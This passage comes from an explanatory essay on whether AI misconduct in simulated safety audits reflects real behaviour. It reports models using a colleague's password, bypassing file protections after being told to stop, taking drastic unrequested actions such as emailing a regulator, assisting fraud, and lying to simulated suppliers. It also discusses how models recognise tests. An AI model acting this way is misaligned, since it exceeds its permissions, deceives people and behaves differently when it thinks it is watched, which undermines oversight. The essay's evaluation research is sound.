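The same uncertainty applies to other tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models that sabotaged code and assisted fraud in experimental scenarios. The weight these cases deserve as evidence depends on whether the models thought the scenarios were real.

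### Making the audits more realistic

If much of the misconduct happens because the target believes the world is fake, more realistic tests should produce less of it. Ahlqvist and colleagues made Petri more realistic in two ways. First, the auditor drafts several versions of each message, a copy of the target criticises them for sounding artificial, and the auditor sends the version the copy rates most lifelike. Second, the researchers run the target inside the software that programmers use with it, such as Claude Code.

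The researchers measured realism by showing a copy of the target model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asking which was more realistic. A copy that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit half the time. The redrafting method raised how often the copy chose the audit from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 2% to 7% for Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. Most of these audits were still easy to recognise.

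Redrafting uses a lot of computing, so the researchers compared it with longer audits that used about as much, in which the auditor could go back and try other approaches. The worst of those attempts showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did. This difference mostly reflects how the researchers picked the attempts, so it gives little support to the argument for discounting. If every attempt has a 10% chance of producing serious misconduct, the worst of eight will show it about 57% of the time, however realistic the attempts are.

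The comparison with ordinary single audits is fairer. In that comparison, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed more concerning behaviour when the audits were more realistic, while GPT-5.5 showed less.

The explanation has more to do with the simulated situations than with whether the models recognised them as simulated. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5 often took drastic, unrequested steps, such as e-mailing a regulator, when it had clear evidence of wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter and no one else to turn to. Realistic audits seldom combine all three conditions, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns inside the company. It had seemed more extreme because the simulator gave it no colleague it could contact. Sonnet 4.6 refused obviously harmful requests but went along with harm buried in routine work, which the cruder audits had not included. Realism therefore changed which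 faults the audits found, so we can't assume that an unrealistic audit exaggerates them.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) instead started from 100 recorded sessions in which people had used a coding agent for real work. They cut each session partway through and had an auditor continue it towards a temptation. In one scenario, the agent's password fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. In another, the agent needs to change a file it has no permission to edit. With three scenarios and three models, this made 900 audits.

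A judge model couldn't reliably tell the continued sessions from the originals. When each was paired with an unrelated real session, the judge chose the continuation 42% of the time and the original 43% of the time, but chose scenarios that the auditor had built from scratch only 29% of the time. In 5 of the 900 audits, the target wondered whether its surroundings were artificial, once because an invented file identifier looked fake, but it never said outright that it was in a test.

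The models still overstepped, using the colleague's password in 1–6% of audits. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also kept bypassing the file protection after being explicitly told not to, while the other two models stopped. The models hardly ever said they believed nothing was real, so a stated belief can't explain this, but a model may suspect a simulation without writing it down. The faults were also mostly minor, and about seven audits in ten got the lowest possible score for overstepping. A model that uses a colleague's password without thinking the session is fake might still refuse to cheat a person it believed was real.

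### Simulated users who are too easily pleased

Even an agent that never suspects it is in a simulation can look careless because of how the simulated people behave. If a simulated customer approves a broken website, the agent has no reason to repair it. Someone reading the transcript will see that the agent delivered shoddy work, but the same agent might have fixed everything if the customer had complained.

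In the earlier comparisons of simulated and real customers, the simulated ones were too cooperative. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether the usual checks on simulated users would catch such errors. They planted ten kinds of fault, including users who approve broken work, abandon their requirements or favour one agent over another, and ran four existing sets of checks. Two of the sets caught six faults, one caught five and one caught none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed how the agents ranked. Some overall scores were higher for users who accepted broken work.

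Their checks caught all ten faults, which is less impressive than it sounds because they designed both. They then compared six user simulators with 351 real sessions. The simulator that ranked agents most accurately was not the one whose users behaved most like real people. A team could therefore choose a simulator because it ranks agents correctly and still get a false picture of how any one agent treats its users.

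This also applies to Vending-Bench, where suppliers who believe every invented quote make lying more profitable than it would be if they checked. Neither side of the dispute can work out how much of the deception comes from this added incentive by asking whether the model knew it was in a simulation.

### What paired evidence would settle

The dispute continues mainly because nobody has compared the same model making the same decision in simulation and in reality. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes turning the operating histories of real cafés, shops and radio stations into repeatable tests. To make this comparison, researchers could find the points in those histories where an agent could have gained by deceiving someone, cut the record just before each one, and let the same model continue in simulation. They would then compare how often it deceived simulated people with how often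 it had deceived real ones.

If the model lied to real suppliers much less often than to simulated ones, and the difference was largest where it had called the supplier simulated, that would be good evidence for discounting misconduct in recognised simulations. If it lied to both about as often, or called real suppliers simulated whenever lying would help it, the institute's recommendation would look right. Researchers would need about 200 independent decisions with each kind of supplier to distinguish a lying rate of 10% from one of 20%. They would need about 2,300 to distinguish 1% from 2%, which is probably more than a few shops will produce before their owners replace the model.

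Histories contain only the temptations that happened to arise. To test others, researchers could hire people to act as suppliers or competitors, with their consent and compensation for any loss. Half of the agents would deal with these people and half with simulated ones. Within each half, researchers would vary how strongly the evidence suggested that the other party was a real person. This would separate the effect of the agent's belief about whether the other party is real from the effect of unrealistic replies, which none of the studies above does.

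Nobody can stage a real attack on a stranger who hasn't consented, so for the most serious misconduct, the real-world data for the comparison has to come from accidents. Developers currently report when a model attacked someone. They would also need to report how many times it had a similar opportunity in real work and did not attack, because without that number they can't calculate a rate to compare with the 60% from the simulated exercises.
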